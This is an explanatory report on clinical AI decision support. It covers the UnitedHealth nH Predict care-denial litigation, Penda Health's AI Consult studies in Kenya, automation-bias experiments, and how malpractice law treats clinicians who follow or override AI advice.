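*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New*, from HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, reports that patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the prior authorisation requests refused by Medicare Advantage insurers in 2023. The insurers overturned more than 80% of the refusals that were appealed. Of every 100 refusals, about ten were overturned, two were upheld and 88 were not appealed. Because most refusals were not appealed, the overall error rate remains almost entirely unknown. The figures also cover all kinds of care, not just nursing homes.

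The Senate found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth in 2019. UnitedHealth began using naviHealth's reviewers and software at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed, which concern whether UnitedHealth kept the promise in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions.

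During discovery, UnitedHealth argued that case managers' targets were irrelevant because only medical directors deny care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins disagreed in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March. She ordered the company to produce performance, pay and disciplinary documents for both case managers and medical directors, but not disciplinary records for every naviHealth employee. She also ordered it to produce documents about how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, but not its source code. She expressly left the question of whether the tool makes coverage decisions for later in the case.

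Since then the dispute has turned partly to the plaintiffs' claim that they overpaid for their insurance, made in Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026). The court's *Scheduling Order* (2026), issued on 1 September, allowed UnitedHealth to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. It also gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to disclose their experts. Elkins told the parties to propose new dates for other deadlines. The May timetable, in the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), called for the plaintiffs to request class status by 31 December 2026 and for the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, but both dates may now slip.

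Three plaintiffs, Carol Clemens, Frank Chester Perry and William Hull, were named as living patients in April 2024 but appear through their estates or executors in UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026).

### Rules on algorithms and prior authorisation

Since January 2024, Medicare has required Medicare Advantage insurers to decide medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, and they cannot rely on software that ignores them. Insurers may apply their own criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established, and must base them on medical evidence. Medicare told STAT that an insurer may use an algorithm to predict a length of stay, but "that prediction alone cannot be used as the basis" for ending care. A qualified clinician must reassess the patient before care ends.

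Because of the word "alone", a medical director who examines the patient's records and also looks at the forecast would seem to comply. The rule as STAT quotes it restricts the grounds for a denial but contains nothing about targets for the staff who choose which cases to refer. Medicare can fine an insurer or stop it from enrolling new members, but STAT reported that the fines are usually too small to matter and that enrolment bans are rare.

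California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, goes further as written. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional, not an insurer's software, may deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and it may not rely solely on group data. An nH Predict forecast on its own would have trouble meeting that last condition. But the law probably does little for Medicare Advantage patients, because federal law overrides most state regulation of their plans, as it overrode most of the claims in the Lokken case.

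Medicare has also brought more prior authorisation into its traditional programme, which had used it sparingly. HEALTH CARE un-covered counts fewer than 400,000 prior authorisation reviews in traditional Medicare in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. Medicare designed its WISeR model (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) to run in six states from January 2026 to the end of 2031. Under the model, technology companies use AI and other tools to review requests for selected services, such as skin substitutes and some knee operations, but not nursing-home stays. A doctor can skip the request, but Medicare then reviews the claim before paying it.

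Under WISeR's terms, a licensed clinician must make any decision to refuse payment, while the companies earn a share of the spending they avert. UnitedHealth likewise says that physicians make every denial at naviHealth. To judge how freely clinicians decide in either case, an auditor would need to check more than who signed the refusal, such as staff targets, the dates on which software prompts a review, and the time clinicians spend on each file.

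## AI Consult in Nairobi, whose warnings must be read but not obeyed

naviHealth measured its staff by how closely patients' stays matched a forecast. Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, also measures how often its clinicians act on a computer's advice. But Penda uses the figure for coaching, and its clinicians can reject any of the advice without giving a reason. Its current tool, AI Consult, only makes them look at serious warnings before they carry on.

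The clinicians in Penda's studies are clinical officers, not physicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinical officers in Kenya study for three years, followed by a one-year supervised internship. They treat patients of every age for almost any illness, often with no senior colleague to ask. Software advice may therefore help them more than it would help a physician, and they may feel less able to reject it, so results from Penda may not apply to physicians.

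### Reminders, a button and an automatic check

Penda's first system, from 2019, used decision trees in the electronic record to remind clinicians of guideline advice for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that guideline adherence rose from 40% to over 90% within 12 months. The reminders may explain only part of the rise, because Penda was doing other quality work at the same time. The 40% is also a national baseline, which may not describe Penda's clinicians. The rules covered few of the situations a clinical officer meets in a day, so they left large gaps in history-taking and diagnosis.

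In February 2024 Penda added the first version of AI Consult, which used a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Clinicians who wanted advice clicked a button and chose what to ask about, such as the treatment plan. This was a very weak form of optional recommendation, because clinicians had to ask for it.

When clinicians had to request the tool's advice, many didn't. Korom and colleagues put use at about 60% of visits. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that clinicians used the tool in 21.7% of 258,106 visits between February and October 2024, with use rising from 4% to 47% over the period. The 60% may describe a later month. The researchers concluded that overconfident clinicians won't use a tool they have to request. However, staff also told them that use depended on how complex the case was, and skipping the tool for a simple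 cold may be a sensible way to save time.

Korom and colleagues report that clinicians who did ask often did not follow correct and useful advice. So in January 2025 Penda introduced a second version, which checks every visit automatically. It runs each time the clinician finishes with one of the main fields in the record: the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the drugs.

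### What each colour asks of the clinician

The software shows one of three colours. Green is a tick, which Penda added because clinicians had been waiting to see whether a warning would appear. Yellow is an optional recommendation, shown as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up about a serious safety problem. The clinician must view and acknowledge it before continuing, but can then leave the decision unchanged.

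A red warning is therefore a soft stop. The acknowledgement shows that the warning was on the screen, but not that the clinician read or considered it.

Penda worked hard to decide what should be red. Missing vital signs were always red, because a clinician can't safely choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Gaps in the patient's history were red at first too, but filling them all would have required much longer notes than Penda's clinicians normally write, so Penda relaxed the threshold to avoid alert fatigue.

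The timing of the warnings also affected how free clinicians were to act on them. Penda first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. An earlier warning leaves the clinician freer to change the plan, and also makes it easier to agree with the software.

### Coaching on unresolved warnings

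Penda's managers mainly tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check in at least one category was still red. If a clinician fixes the problem, the software checks again and the colour normally changes, so a high rate means that clinicians have missed warnings, clicked past them or disagreed with them.

Penda could compare this rate with the rate among clinicians without access, for whom the software logged its warnings but hid them. In the first month, clinicians who saw the warnings left only slightly fewer visits in red than those who didn't. Penda's reviewers thought the red warnings were generally good, and managers began pressing clinicians to respond to them.

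They appointed respected colleagues at each clinic to promote the tool and gave clinicians one-to-one coaching. They also sent every clinician with access their own "left in red" rate and their decile among colleagues. The rate among these clinicians fell from 35–40% at the start to 20%. It stayed at about 40% among clinicians whose warnings were hidden.

A clinician could dismiss a red warning without explanation, but the dismissal counted towards a score that managers saw. This resembles the peer comparison emails in the American antibiotic trial, except that here the employer calculated the score. Korom and colleagues describe praise for clinicians who used the tool well and mention no penalties.

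A visit left in red counts as a failure in the score, even if the clinician had good reason to reject the warning. One clinician complained of getting red warnings for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of visits found a treatment error in 68% of those left in red for treatment, compared with 34% of those left in green. The colour is clearly informative, but nearly a third of the red treatment plans had no meaningful error.

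By the end of the study, about a tenth of clinicians left no visits in red. Unless they never received a mistaken warning, some of them must have changed a reasonable plan or added wording to the notes that cleared the warning.

Robert Korom of Penda told TIME that the findings had "shifted what we expect as standard of care within Penda". If an employer expects its clinicians to have the tool, those who often disregard it may find it harder to justify doing so, even though the screen has not changed.

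### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their two groups total 39,579. They asked 108 physicians to read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without telling them which clinicians had the tool.

In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors, 32% fewer errors in taking the history and 10% fewer in choosing tests. In absolute terms, the tool prevented about one treatment error every 14 visits, which implies that the physicians found such errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

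Those error rates are very high, and UCSF's *Editor's Pick* warns that they and an unusual way of measuring diagnostic errors may have inflated the result. When two of the physicians read the same notes, their agreement on whether the notes contained an error was also low, between 0.22 and 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A more basic problem is that the physicians judged clinicians only by their notes. The tool encourages fuller notes, and by the end of the study the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A clinician who asked the right question but didn't record the answer would look careless. Better record-keeping may therefore account for some of the improvement.

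One way to separate the two is to have a physician see the same patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) used this design at two Nigerian clinics in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* Health workers drafted a care plan and could revise it after reading a language model's comments. Physicians on site examined and treated the same patients, then rated the draft and final plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also compared both plans with laboratory results.

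The share of visits whose first check was red fell from 45% to 35% among Penda's clinicians with the tool, and stayed at 45% to 50% among the rest. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the software flagged them. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes in ways that avoid a red result. If they did learn to avoid mistakes, the tool left them better able to decide for themselves.

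Visits took longer with the tool, at a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. The gap was largest in visits where the tool ran most often, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to warnings. All 36 clinicians who answered an anonymous survey said the tool improved their care, but 21 others with access did not reply.

Seven of the study's 18 authors worked at OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, the model inside AI Consult. OpenAI also paid for the study, chose the physicians who rated the notes, and took part in the analysis and reporting. The raters were not told which group each note came from, which limits how far OpenAI's involvement could have biased their ratings, but independent confirmation still matters more than usual.

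The study also does not show how much of the benefit came from coaching. With the tool, treatment errors were 4% lower in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% lower once coaching had begun. But in the meantime Penda had also cut the software's average response time to under three seconds and made the warnings more reliable. Warnings that appeared before the clinician had moved on might have reduced errors further even without coaching.

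Korom and colleagues judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented two deaths during the study. In one case, a clinician without access to the tool treated a young adult with chest pain while the software logged several red warnings that nobody could see. In the other, the software recommended oxygen for an infant whose oxygen level was low, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw that advice because red warnings did not yet appear reliably.

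### A trial with no clear effect on patients

Four days after that study ended, a larger research group began a randomised trial of the same tool at Penda. The group assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) published the results in Nature Medicine as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*.

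The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of Kenyan family physicians classified the cases without seeing which clinicians had the tool.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 106 | 103 |
| Main measure | Errors in a sample of notes | Treatment failure within 14 days |
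| With the tool | 13% fewer treatment errors | 2.2% of patients |
| Without the tool | – | 2.0% of patients |
| Pressure to act on red warnings | Coaching and ranking | No added incentives or enforcement |
| Funder | OpenAI | Gates Foundation |

Treatment failure was slightly more common with the tool in the raw figures, but its odds were 23% lower with the tool after adjustment for the clinic and the clinician. The result seems to have reversed partly because the two groups were unevenly distributed across clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. The adjusted estimate is the fairer comparison, but its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

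OpenAI had no role in running the trial or analysing its results, though it had given Penda computing credits and technical help to develop the tool. Two authors, including Korom, hold stock options in Penda.

The panel also reviewed notes from 2,000 visits. Clinicians with the tool had about 70% higher odds of getting a better rating for the recorded diagnosis and for the treatment plan. The panel then looked at 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and the rest neutral.

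Clinicians followed 19.5% of these warnings fully and 57.3% in part, and disregarded 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Since most of the advice was sound, the panel presumably wanted clinicians to follow more of it. Requiring clinicians to acknowledge a warning evidently doesn't ensure that they act on it.

### How care can improve while outcomes stay the same

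Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's investigators, said in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even a real improvement in clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly when many illnesses clear up without treatment.

The tool may prevent too few treatment failures for the trial to detect reliably. As a rough calculation, suppose it prevents treatment errors in 7 of every 100 visits, as the 2025 study suggests, and that one in 20 of those errors would have led to treatment failure within two weeks. The tool would then prevent about 3 or 4 of the 20 failures expected per 1,000 patients without it. The trial had enough patients to detect a fall from 20 to 10. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool prevented 5 failures per 1,000, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to 1 caused.

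Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. For example, correctly diagnosing high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later. But the trial found no increase in such diagnoses, and no clear change in how often patients with a fever got the right antibiotic treatment (42% with the tool, 46% without). If the overall treatment plans were really better, one might expect these specific decisions to improve too. The numbers of patients were small, but it's possible that clinicians improved their notes more than their care.

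Other explanations concern the setting. Clinicians ignored or only partly followed most red warnings, which would weaken any effect. Penda already audited its clinicians and gave them feedback, so it may have had less room to improve than an ordinary Kenyan clinic. If the new randomisation placed clinicians who had already used the tool in the group without it, they would have kept whatever they had learned.

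Patient reports can also mislead. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients sought care outside Penda after receiving a drug that the reviewing physicians thought inappropriate, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate drugs. Some patients apparently went elsewhere for the antibiotic that a careful clinician had refused them. Counting further visits as failures could therefore make good prescribing look worse.

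Detecting a modest effect on hospital admissions and deaths would be expensive and might take more than 100,000 patients, and the researchers decided not to extend the trial. They found that spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents per patient, while the language model cost about 4 cents.

### When the advice is wrong

Some clinicians at Penda followed bad advice, although disregarding good advice was the more common failure. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had used the on-request version of the software. It gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and the harmful recommendation appeared in the final notes for 67 of them.

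This could be automation bias, though some clinicians may have planned the same treatment before they consulted the tool. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits reviewed, so they did not accept every suggestion. In 118 visits, the final notes fully removed a risk present in the clinician's first draft. The tool probably did more good than harm by this measure, but the margin was narrower than one would expect given that its management advice matched local guidelines 99% of the time.

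Penda's own early audit of 100 cases found no harmful advice. At a rate of 7.8%, it should have found about eight, so the two groups of reviewers were probably applying different standards. A hospital that relies on its own staff to approve a tool could also miss harmful advice.

Randomised experiments give clearer evidence, because researchers can plant the errors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 American hospital clinicians reviewed written cases of patients with severe breathing trouble. Without AI, they got 73% of the diagnoses right. Advice from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, while advice from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3. Accuracy with the biased model was only about 2 points higher when clinicians also saw which parts of the X-ray it had relied on, and that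 difference could have been chance.

Training doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Half of them received advice with errors planted in three of six cases, and they scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice was correct throughout. Part of that gap comes from losing good advice rather than being misled, but the experiment had no group working without AI to show how much. Both experiments tested real clinicians on written cases, and people may check more carefully when a mistake could hurt someone.

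Older research suggests that the kind of accountability matters. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), students did a simulated flying task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer problems and followed fewer bad instructions.

Penda's "left in red" score holds clinicians accountable for whether the software still shows a red warning at the end of the visit. Penda could instead have physicians review a sample of red warnings, as the trial's panel did, and score clinicians on whether their response was justified. A well-founded decision to reject a warning would then count in the clinician's favour. This costs more than an automatic count, but a small monthly sample for each clinician might be enough for coaching.

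### Whether an extra click makes clinicians think

If clinicians need an extra click to reject advice but not to accept it, the confirmation step works much like a default, and they may accept more bad advice along with the good. Designers often add such steps hoping that clinicians will pause and reconsider.

Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) report in *SimClinician* that acceptance of an AI's ratings of depression and post-traumatic stress rose by 22.9 percentage points when accepting a rating took one click but rejecting it required a further confirmation. Computer programs standing in for psychologists made all 480,000 simulated decisions, based on 276 recorded interviews.

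The result depends heavily on a rule the researchers wrote into the simulation. When a simulated psychologist chose to override the AI but the probability of that choice was below a set threshold, the program changed the override to an acceptance. The researchers therefore assumed that an extra click deters half-hearted objections, and used the simulation to calculate how many it would remove. The simulation did not test whether real psychologists would give up, persist or look at the evidence again. The simulated psychologists did not look again, so if real ones behaved the same way, the extra step would produce agreement without further thought.

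Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues instead that agreeing with an AI should take more effort than disagreeing. He writes about software that classifies bone marrow cells, and would require a pathologist to document their agreement before the AI's finding enters the medical record. Inaction would then at least not count as consent. But his essay offers no data, and a pathologist who has to confirm every routine finding may soon do it automatically, much as prescribers in Alabama clicked through their allergy warnings.

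Penda's red warnings fall between these designs, because the clinician has to click whether or not they agree. Clinicians fully followed only a fifth of the warnings in the trial, so the click did not make them accept everything, but there is little sign that it made them think. A direct test would randomise clinicians to acknowledge a red warning with either a click or a one-sentence reason, and then have physicians judge each warning. A useful step would lead clinicians to follow more of the good warnings and reject more of the bad ones. A step that only increased agreement would increase both the benefit from good advice and the harm from mistakes.

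## What law and professional rules ask of a clinician who overrides

In the Nairobi trial, a panel of family physicians judged whether clinicians had responded sensibly to red warnings, and the clinicians did not risk their licences or savings. If a patient comes to harm, a court or medical board may judge the same kind of decision years later, knowing the outcome. A clinician who expects this may follow or reject advice for reasons that have little to do with the patient.

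### The standard of care

To win a malpractice case, a patient must show that a physician departed from the standard of care and that the departure caused an injury (Maliha, Gerke and colleagues, 2021). The standard has traditionally been what the physician's peers would do, locally or nationally. A hospital's pathway is evidence of that standard but doesn't define it. Most courts have declined to treat even clinical guidelines as definitive proof of the standard, and look at the particular case instead.

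A physician doesn't commit malpractice just by leaving a pathway, and following one doesn't guarantee protection from liability. Physicians have to apply the standard of care themselves, whatever the software recommends. Courts have let claims proceed against a practitioner who relied on an intake form that didn't ask for a complete history, and Maliha and colleagues think similar reasoning would leave physicians responsible for acting on an AI's errors.

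American courts may come to rely less on custom. In 2024 the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and academics, completed a restatement of malpractice law, which courts can adopt but don't have to. Custom informs the standard of care under the restatement but doesn't determine it, according to UNLV's *The Custom-Based Standard of Care*. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* adds that juries could sometimes find a customary practice inadequate. The restatement also endorses evidence-based guidelines, but doesn't settle how to deal with their uneven quality. Under this approach, a physician would presumably have a weaker defence for overriding a well-founded pathway out of local habit, and a stronger one for overriding an outdated pathway because of new evidence.

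A patient's lawyer can argue that a hospital's pathway is the standard of care even if the hospital calls it advisory. Kenneth Rashbaum, a lawyer whom Kusterbeck interviewed about computer-generated advice in emergency departments, says the patient's side would argue that the hospital should have vetted the tool before using it and wouldn't have adopted it without regarding it as good care, so a doctor who did something else departed from the standard. The jury would then only have to decide whether the departure caused the injury and how much to award. Rashbaum calls this "a frighteningly simple argument" that might persuade many judges.

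That argument conflicts with how most courts treat guidelines, though, and the hospital's own documents may help rebut it. If a hospital designed its pathway for 80% of patients, as the children's hospital in Philadelphia did, the defence can point out that the hospital expected clinicians to depart from it for some patients. Victor Moldovan, another lawyer in Kusterbeck's article, says that a pathway is always a suggestion and that each physician must decide whether it suits the patient.

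### Right or wrong advice, followed or rejected

When an AI recommends a treatment, liability depends on whether the advice was right, whether the physician followed it, and whether the recommended treatment was standard care.

W. Nicholson Price and colleagues worked through the resulting eight scenarios in JAMA in 2019. According to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, they concluded that a physician would be liable only for departing from the standard of care and thereby injuring the patient. Applied to each combination, this rule gives the following results:

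| Physician's response | AI's advice | If the AI advised standard care | If the AI advised something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | Right | No injury | No injury |
| Followed | Wrong | Injury, physician protected | Injury, physician liable |
| Rejected | Right | Injury, physician liable | Injury, physician protected |
| Rejected | Wrong | No injury | No injury |

The table is simplified, since a patient can do badly after excellent care, but it shows that a legally safe decision can be a poor one. A physician who rejects correct but unusual advice is protected from liability even though the patient is harmed. Price and colleagues concluded that the legally safest way to use AI was to confirm decisions a physician would have made anyway, which loses much of its potential benefit.

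They also expected the law to change. According to HealthExec, they thought courts would accept reliance on AI as a defence for unusual treatment well before holding physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the present as a transition in which using AI isn't yet customary and failing to use it isn't yet negligent. According to the review, a clinician may face liability either for following a wrong recommendation or for disregarding a correct one.

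Maliha and colleagues explain that a hospital can also be liable for its employees' negligence and perhaps for failing to vet the software. Their example is a hospital with mostly elderly patients that buys a blood pressure algorithm trained on younger, healthier people. Developers are harder to sue, because courts have been reluctant to apply product liability to software. Sara Gerke, a law professor who worked on both papers, told Medical Economics (2025) that physicians and hospitals still carry the burden of liability. Her team held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, most of whom accepted that the final responsibility was theirs.

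Few courts have tested any of this. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha started with 803 court cases and found 51 decisions worth studying on physical injuries from AI or other software, some of them unrelated to healthcare. In England, the body that handles negligence claims against the National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites.

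### When agreeing is cheaper

Wei, Verona and colleagues argue in *Explainability matters* (2025) that a physician who cares only about liability will usually agree with an AI that gives no explanation. If the physician agrees and the AI is wrong, the matching opinion suggests that the mistake was reasonable, and the manufacturer may share the blame. If the physician disagrees and the AI is right, the physician bears the whole loss.

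They express this as a simple model, which is easiest to follow in terms of costs. Let L be the cost of full liability, s the share the physician pays after agreeing with a wrong AI, and p the probability that the AI is right. The expected cost is then:

- (1 − p) × s × L for agreeing
- p × L for disagreeing

Agreeing is cheaper when p is greater than s/(1 + s). If the physician would pay the full amount either way, s is 1 and the threshold for p is 50%. If the physician would pay half, the threshold falls to about 33%.

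Wei and colleagues treat p as the system's overall accuracy, but the model is more informative about autonomy if p is the physician's own estimate for one patient. Suppose a physician has examined the patient and thinks the AI is 60% likely to be wrong. The physician would pay half the cost, L, of a mistake shared with the AI, and all of it for a mistake made alone. Agreeing then has an expected cost of 0.3L and disagreeing 0.4L, so the physician expects to pay less by following advice that is probably bad for the patient.

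The model assumes that every mistake leads to a claim, and it leaves out the patient's health, which most physicians care about more than a lawsuit. It also conflicts with the rule that Price and colleagues described, under which a physician can reject unusual advice and give standard care without any liability. Wei and colleagues' result depends on courts counting disagreement with an AI against the physician even when the treatment was standard, and experiments with the public suggest that jurors do count it that way.

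Wei and colleagues recommend AI that explains itself, because a physician can then check its reasoning instead of receiving only an answer. An explanation may help in court, but it won't necessarily improve the decision. In the experiment with a deliberately biased model, clinicians did little better when they could see which parts of the X-ray it had used.

### What mock jurors decided

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked American adults to judge an invented case in which a physician consults an AI about the dose of a chemotherapy drug for a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommends either the standard dose of 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the physician accepts or rejects the advice. The patient is harmed in every version. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable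 physician could have made that decision, with a higher rating implying less liability.

The study ran in March 2020 and included 1,356 people after the researchers excluded those who failed comprehension checks or had other problems. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with 1,202 Americans.

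| AI recommended | Physician | Dose the patient got | Rating, 2020 | Rating, repeat study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Nonstandard dose | Accepted | Nonstandard | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Nonstandard dose | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Nonstandard | 3.87 | 4.74 |

The first and third rows are the most relevant to a clinician who overrides. In both, the patient got the standard dose and was harmed. In the first study, the physician who gave that dose against the AI's advice scored 1.22 points lower than the one who gave it on the AI's advice, although both were equally safe from liability under the rule that Price and colleagues described. Among physicians who accepted the AI's advice, the one who gave the standard dose scored only 0.68 points higher than the one who gave the nonstandard dose, and the gap was the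 same among those who rejected the advice. Participants therefore put more weight on agreement with the AI than on standard care.

Tobia and colleagues conclude, more cautiously, that rejecting the nonstandard advice doesn't protect the physician. The difference between accepting and rejecting it was 0.54 points, which they had decided in advance to treat as small.

The repeat study found the same order but smaller gaps. Agreement with the AI added about 0.4 points and standard care about 0.3. The public may have become less impressed by AI, or the difference may come from the sample, since the researchers excluded nearly half of the participants.

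Tacconelli and colleagues also asked 248 physicians at German university hospitals, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. The physicians rated accepting the AI's standard advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. They rated a colleague who accepted the nonstandard dose about as highly as one who accepted the standard dose. Doctors evidently judge other doctors more leniently overall, but they too gave a lower rating to the one who rejected standard advice.

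A second group of experiments used radiology, where the AI either finds or misses something on a scan. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study of more than 1,300 people, published in NEJM AI. In one of its two cases, a radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Here is how often participants sided with the patient suing:

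- just over 56% when the case didn't mention AI
- 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too
- nearly 75% when the AI had found it

Participants sided with the plaintiff slightly less often when the AI had agreed with the radiologist, and much more often when it had disagreed. They were more lenient toward the radiologist when told how often the AI errs. For example, when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, support for the plaintiff fell from half to a third once participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that without that information people assume AI gets everything right.

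A radiologist who disagrees with an AI is easier to defend legally if someone has measured the AI's error rate, ideally on the hospital's own patients. A hospital that never measures the error rate of a tool it buys leaves its radiologists without that evidence.

The same research group then varied whether the radiologist read the scan before seeing the AI's result. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 people read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI warning of a brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if the radiologist had also read it once before seeing the AI's result.

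In the second version, the radiologist was wrong twice, but participants still judged them more kindly. This may be because the first reading showed that the radiologist had looked carefully and independently. Wei and colleagues cite research in which radiologists stayed most independent when the AI gave its opinion after theirs. A hospital could therefore protect both the radiologist's judgement and their legal position by having them read once before seeing the AI's opinion and once after, though two readings take more time than one.

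Grayson Baird, who co-wrote both radiology studies, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects radiologists to respond by ordering follow-up scans and tests that patients don't need. This is defensive medicine, care that a physician gives mainly to avoid a lawsuit.

All of these experiments are limited as evidence about real trials because participants read a short summary alone, without opposing experts, cross-examination or jury deliberation. Most malpractice claims settle before reaching a jury, although Tobia and colleagues point out that lawyers settle with a likely verdict in mind. Participants also always knew that the patient had been harmed, so they never saw cases in which a physician overrode bad advice and nothing happened. None of the experiments tested whether a written reason for rejecting the advice would have changed the result,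 which a hospital would most want to know before requiring one.

### Whether to write down that the advice was seen

Lawyers disagree about what a clinician should put in the record. Moldovan says that a physician doesn't have to mention the recommendation, but should record the patient's history, other illnesses and medications, the physician's assessment, and support for the decision, so that a reader can see why the treatment made sense.

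Rashbaum warns against recording that the physician saw the software's advice. Such a record could lead the patient's lawyers to demand documents about how the algorithm was developed, which would be expensive and distract the jury from the patient's care. It could also support a claim that the physician relied on the software instead of clinical judgement.

Sokol takes nearly the opposite view. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports his advice that clinicians should write down why they followed or refused a recommendation, and that "the software advised it" isn't a sufficient reason. The review supports him for a non-legal reason: a hospital can't monitor disagreements that nobody writes down.

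Rashbaum's advice works only if the software keeps no record of the alert. Many record systems log when an alert appeared and what the clinician clicked, so a patient's lawyer may learn about the alert anyway, and a chart that never explains the decision then looks worse. Clinicians also can't stay silent where the system requires a reason, as it did for allergy alerts in Alabama and for departures from cancer pathways at Roswell Park.

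The content of the entry probably matters more than whether it mentions the software. For Adam Hart's dialysis patient, the note could record that her kidneys might not clear two litres of fluid and that the physician chose a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. That would satisfy Moldovan and Sokol, and it would give Rashbaum's imagined opponent little to criticise. An entry reading only "Alert overridden, clinical judgement" would not meet any of their concerns because it omits the clinical reason.

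Giving a careless reason for an override may be legally worse for a doctor than giving none. At most of the hospitals that Wright and colleagues studied, a doctor could answer a drug interaction alert with "will monitor" without ordering any monitoring. If the doctor orders none and the patient later bleeds, that entry is evidence that the doctor knew of the risk and named the right precaution but didn't take it. Hospitals that make clinicians pick a reason from a menu to override an alert are creating legal records that their staff may regard as a formality.

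### What medical boards and regulators require

A medical board can discipline a physician even if no patient sues. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the boards that license American physicians, issued guidance on AI in 2024. Under that guidance, physicians who follow an AI's recommendation should be prepared to explain why, while those who depart from it should document their reasons and be prepared to defend the decision if the patient does badly.

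The guidance isn't binding on state boards, but they may draw on it when judging a complaint. It rightly treats agreement as a decision that needs a reason. In practice, though, only a physician who disagrees has to write the reason down. That is a form of required justification, and the extra writing adds up for a physician who sees dozens of recommendations in a shift. A board that wanted to avoid favouring agreement could ask for a written reason only when the decision carries serious risk, whether the physician agrees or disagrees.

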